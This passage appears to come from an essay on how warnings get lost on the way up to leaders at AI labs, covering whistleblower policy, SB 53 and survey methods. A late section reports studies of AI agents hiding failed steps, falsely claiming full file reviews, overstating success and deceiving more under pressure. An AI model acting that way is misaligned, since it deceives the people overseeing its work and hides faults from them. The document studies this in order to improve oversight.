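Open discussion of large risks might also make it easier to admit small problems. An engineer who has watched a vice president thank someone for questioning the whole strategy may feel safer reporting a bug. But she may just as easily notice that the person he thanked was a famous researcher whose objection didn't delay anything, and feel no safer.

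Since 2024, the change has been mainly in general warnings. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. They wanted anonymous ways to reach boards and regulators and a promise that companies would not retaliate. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Some laws and company policies have since moved toward what the signers wanted, and by September 2026 current employees were giving estimates of the chance of human extinction under their own names. The letter may have helped, but by then several of the most powerful people in the industry were saying similar things, which makes it much safer for employees to do so.

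It is unknown whether employees have also become more willing to report faults in their own projects. The episodes above are little help, because staff spoke up in both of the well-documented cases. A survey asking lab employees whether they had recently held back a specific problem, and from whom, could help, but none appears to be public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, was asking its staff a version of this question in 2015.

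The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may produce better evidence. If the courts order OpenAI to hand over its internal messages, readers could compare what the reviewers wrote in June 2025 with what the decision-makers saw.

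## What the research predicts for growing AI labs and safety teams

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much bad news fails to reach leaders at AI labs. Research on hospitals, software projects and student volunteers suggests six predictions, some much better supported than others.

| Prediction | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New managers and reorganizations cost a growing lab more warnings than the added layer does | Sound arithmetic, untested behavior | Candor depends on how many levels people are from the top, but not on how long they have had their manager |
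| Concerns without solid data get lost first | Moderate | Vague concerns reach executives as often as documented ones |
| Where staff can easily find other jobs, futility silences more people than fear | Weak | Stronger protection brings out more withheld problems than faster answers do |
| News that threatens a release date gets softened most | Moderate | Equally serious faults change as little on the way up before a launch as at other times |
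| Executives rate safety practice higher than the staff closest to testing | Strong, but from hospitals | Both groups give the same answers, or executives give worse ones |
| A safety team under the executive responsible for release loses more warnings than one with its own line to the board | Mostly theory | A team gains its own line, and its warnings reach the board no more often and no sooner |

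### New managers and reorganizations

If each manager has eight direct reports, Anthropic's growth since the end of 2024 adds about 0.83 of a management layer. If every manager passes on 80 percent of warnings, the added depth cuts the number reaching the top by about 17 percent. A company with three handoffs would see about the same reduction without growing if its managers began passing on 75 percent of warnings instead of 80.

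The five-point drop is an assumption, but a drop of that size seems likely when many managers are new. Managers who doubt their own ability ask for less input, and employees who have just changed managers have seen little of how the new one reacts. No study has compared the effect of new managers with the effect of a deeper hierarchy.

The prediction could fail if newcomers speak more freely than veterans. A new hire hasn't learned which project the director is attached to, and may be alarmed by a fault that everyone else is used to. A reorganization can also remove a manager who was blocking reports.

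Growth adds layers and new managers together, so comparing a lab before and after a year of growth would not separate their effects on upward reporting. Comparing people within one lab works better, because some staff five levels down have had the same manager for two years, while some two levels down got a new one last month.

### Early signs without solid data

One of the five beliefs Detert and Edmondson identified is that people need data or a solution before they speak up. Consistent with this, the anesthesiologists in the speaking-up trial hesitated most often because they were unsure about the problem. In Vaughan's account, Thiokol's engineers lost their argument partly because they lacked the kind of data NASA demanded. But no study seems to have tracked both vague and well-documented concerns through the same company.

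This matters for safety work because the early signs are often ambiguous. Suppose an old model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, and its successor misbehaves in three of its first 1,000 runs. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of seeing three or more failures. If the new rate held for 5,000 runs, the probability of a rate that high arising by chance would be less than 1 in 4,000. But an engineer who followed good statistical practice and waited for that evidence might not report the problem until after the launch.

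A lab also cannot count on events to correct a mistake quickly. McEntire argues that false reassurance lasts longer where consequences are slow to arrive. A trading desk usually finds out about a bad call within hours. A lab that releases a model after a faulty safety test may see no harm for months, and may take that as evidence that the test worked.

Safety researchers routinely work with uncertainty, and many would readily write "20 percent chance this is real". A lab that rewards such estimates may hear about vague worries sooner than a hospital would. But a busy director could still turn 20 percent into "probably nothing" when passing the estimate on.

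### Futility where jobs are plentiful

In the earlier inequality, an easy job market lowers C, the loss to someone who suffers for speaking up. The engineer in that example kept quiet because she saw a 20 percent risk of a loss of 30. If a rival lab would hire her next week, the loss might be only 10. Her expected loss would then fall from 6 to 2, and she would speak up. But if she thinks nobody will act on what she says, job offers won't make speaking up worth the effort.

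No study here tests that argument by comparing employees who could leave easily with employees who couldn't. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also cite work suggesting that employees who feel unheard on one subject may stop passing up information on any subject. A researcher whose plea for a pause got no answer might not report a broken test.

Being able to find another job easily may not make people at AI labs more willing to speak up. Unvested stock options can make leaving very expensive even for someone with several job offers, and a researcher whose specialty exists at only a few companies may worry that her reputation will follow her to her next employer. People who can leave easily may also do so instead of speaking up, in which case the lab loses them and doesn't hear their concerns.

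A lab could test the prediction by giving some departments faster answers to concerns and others stronger protection against retaliation, choosing which at random.

### News that threatens a release date

Surveys of software projects found more slanted reporting on large and important projects, and more optimistic reports where the executive in charge had power over the manager's career. A major model launch is a large and important project, and its executive has that power. In Dibble's experiment, people took longer to speak as the news they had to deliver got worse. These findings are consistent with each other, but the surveys are correlational and the experiment used a made-up test score.

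The prediction probably applies better to safety findings than to ordinary delays. A manager gains little by hiding a missing feature, because everyone will notice it on launch day, whereas a product can ship after a weak safety test and nobody may ever find out. But staff who have watched their lab delay a release over safety may conclude that it welcomes hearing about safety concerns.

A lab could check for this distortion by comparing an engineer's first note about a fault with the sentence that reached the executive. All summaries probably get shorter before a launch because everyone is busy, so the lab could also compare how much detail good and bad results lost in the same weeks. Haste should strip detail from both, so a greater loss from the bad results would suggest that managers were not merely in a hurry.

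### What executives think of safety practice

The evidence comes from hospitals. In most of the surveys described earlier, including the large American one, senior managers saw fewer safety problems than front-line staff did.

Among physicians in the American survey, however, the gap nearly disappeared, perhaps because senior physicians still treat patients. Many AI executives trained as researchers, and those who still read test results may see much the same picture as their staff. They also talk about the dangers of AI as gloomily as anyone, but an executive could believe that AI might kill everyone and still consider their own company's testing excellent, so a survey has to ask about the testing specifically.

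A difference of opinion between executives and safety staff would not prove that information had gone missing, since pessimists may be drawn to safety work. Factual questions help rule out that explanation. If executives say the last release skipped no planned safety tests, but the records show it skipped three, the testers' pessimism cannot explain the discrepancy.

### Whom the safety team reports to

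McEntire argues that distortion grows when the person who reads a report also evaluates its author. He draws on the economist Canice Prendergast's 1993 model, the "theory of yes men". In that model, a boss who cannot easily verify a subordinate's work judges it partly by whether it matches what he already believes. The subordinate therefore has a reason to shade her findings toward the boss's opinion, even if he wants the truth. An executive responsible for a release is likely to start out believing that the AI model is nearly ready.

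The model gives a reason to expect the effect but doesn't measure it. The Columbia board recommended a similar separation after studying one organization, and no one seems to have compared AI labs with different reporting lines.

Independence also has a drawback, because outsiders hear about fewer problems. Suppose a safety team inside the product group learns of 90 percent of problems, but only half of those get past the release executive, so the board learns of 45 percent. If an independent team learns of 60 percent and gets 80 percent of those to the board, the board learns of 48 percent, only slightly more. The directors may also meet only a few times a year and struggle to interpret a test result. A lab could instead keep its safety engineers inside product teams and have someone outside those teams decide their pay and promotion, which would remove the incentive Prendergast describes.

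### Open messaging, outspoken staff and safety missions

AI labs differ from most of the organizations in this research in ways that could reduce distortion. An engineer who can post a concern in a channel that the chief executive reads doesn't have to pass it up through managers.

Employees seem to share many of their worries with peers rather than managers. When Jacob Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote approvingly that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times, which suggests that colleagues had been sharing these worries mainly with one another. In the credit unions that Detert and colleagues studied, such talk among peers was associated with worse results. An open channel also has a large audience, which is a drawback for employees who believe they must not embarrass the boss in public.

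Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". A group can demand a pause without exposing any one member, but it helps much less with a fault that only three people know about.

Hiring outspoken people should increase how much staff speak up, but Sherf and colleagues found that how much people speak up does little to predict how much they withhold. A candidate who argues well in an interview is disagreeing with a stranger who has asked her to, but two years later she may have to disagree with a friend who approves her stock grants.

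A safety mission should make people feel more responsible for reporting problems and care more about fixing them. It can also give them a respectable reason to keep quiet. If staff believe the world is safer when their lab is ahead, they will see a delay as dangerous in itself, and a manager can soften a warning without feeling guilty. It is unknown which effect is stronger.

### Company policies, SB 53 and the EU code

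In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's scaling policy from the same year committed the company to safeguards for more capable models and let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. Because that channel is for reporting broken commitments, an engineer with a puzzling test result may not think it is meant for her. Neither company appears to have published figures on how often people use these channels.

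California's SB 53, which the legislature passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to give employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report.

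Of the provisions, the monthly update fits the research best, because people who never hear what happened to their reports tend to stop making them. The quarterly deadline for directors to see reports is slower. If a report is equally likely to arrive in any week of a 13-week quarter, there is about an 85 percent chance that a launch two weeks later will come before that deadline. Officers also see the reports, so the head of a release may read a complaint about that release unless it accuses him personally.

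The law protects employees less when their warnings are ambiguous. A "catastrophic risk" must be a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee must also believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". Three odd runs in 1,000 would rarely qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* predicts that this threshold will discourage reports. It also notes that using the internal channel requires only good faith, while the law's protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". An employee could therefore report in good faith through the channel, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under that provision if her boss punishes her.

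It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI notes that contractors aren't covered, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a business with over $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

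Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite research finding that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. Evidence of whether employees use the law should start to appear in 2027, when California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymized summaries of covered employees' reports. The summaries will omit concerns that never leave the company, which are the most informative about upward reporting.

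The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to asking for a measurement. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people use and managers act on. These are only examples, so a company can sign the code without running such a survey. Comfort is also an imperfect measure, since most of the people in the Milliken interviews who called themselves generally comfortable had still kept quiet about something important.

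### AI agents as a new bottom layer

An engineer who delegates work to AI agents often learns about a failed step only from the agent's own report, which adds another layer of reporting below her. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or similar obstacles. When agents could not open the file they needed, they failed to say so in 62.5 percent of cases on average. Telling three of the models to report problems and not to guess roughly halved the concealment, but it still happened in 25 to 50 percent of cases. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format also helped. Similarly, a status form might work better if it has room for more than a date.

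Newer models still do this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, with nothing broken and no pressure to lie. Agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, they claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that looked at every file. Making agents delegate to subagents, which in effect adds a layer, got more files read, but agents still hid the gap in 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding on purpose, so agents may do better on routine work.

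The best figure for everyday use comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which checked 435 of the agents' reports from real programming sessions against the records. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. At that rate, if an engineer summarizes five independent reports, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one contains such a claim, which she could pass on in good faith.

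Agents' reporting errors tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), all nine final reports that the record did not support claimed that the work was complete, while the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent's report of failure therefore deserves more trust than its report of success. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on paired versions of the same task, one neutral and one that added pressure, a reward, weak oversight or conflicting goals. The additions raised the rate of deceptive behavior by an average of 42 percentage points. The rate was lowest in software engineering, perhaps because running the code exposes a false claim.

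Automated chains can lose information without any deception. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working agent system in which a specific server error passed through three steps, each reasonable on its own. Each step removed some detail about the cause, and the alert that reached a human contained nothing anyone could act on. In the same system, a summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it reported that everything was in order.

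Agents' misreporting resembles that of human subordinates more in its result than in its cause. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to have finished a job, though they did not test this. If they are right, managing agents more kindly won't help, but checking their logs might, because agents leave complete logs and people do not. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares agents' reports with their logs. It caught 87 percent of the unsupported claims, while a model simply asked to look for them caught 60 percent.

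### Measurements a lab could run

A lab could ask staff at every level, from testers to the chief executive, the same questions. The most useful question would be whether they have held back a specific problem with their own project in the past three months, and from whom. General questions about openness are easier to answer but would not show this.

People on small teams may not believe that such a survey is anonymous. One solution is to have everyone secretly flip a coin and answer "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth. Only those who get tails answer honestly, so no single "yes" shows that someone held something back. If 60 percent of 400 employees say yes, about 50 percent did so because of the coin. The other 10 percent come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20 percent of all staff held something back. The coin flips make this estimate less precise, and it could be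 off by about 10 points either way.

The lab could also measure the time from when someone first notices a fault to when a person with the authority to act decides what to do. Test logs and messages usually show the starting date, and later reports show where the information was held up and how the description of the fault changed. The sample should include faults that turned out to be harmless as well as those that caused trouble.

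The measure also needs to account for faults that are still open. If a lab resolves six out of ten faults in an average of four days and the other four have been open for two months, the four-day average covers only the easy ones. Grading managers on the result would also be a mistake, because a manager can shorten the time by asking engineers not to write anything down until they are sure.
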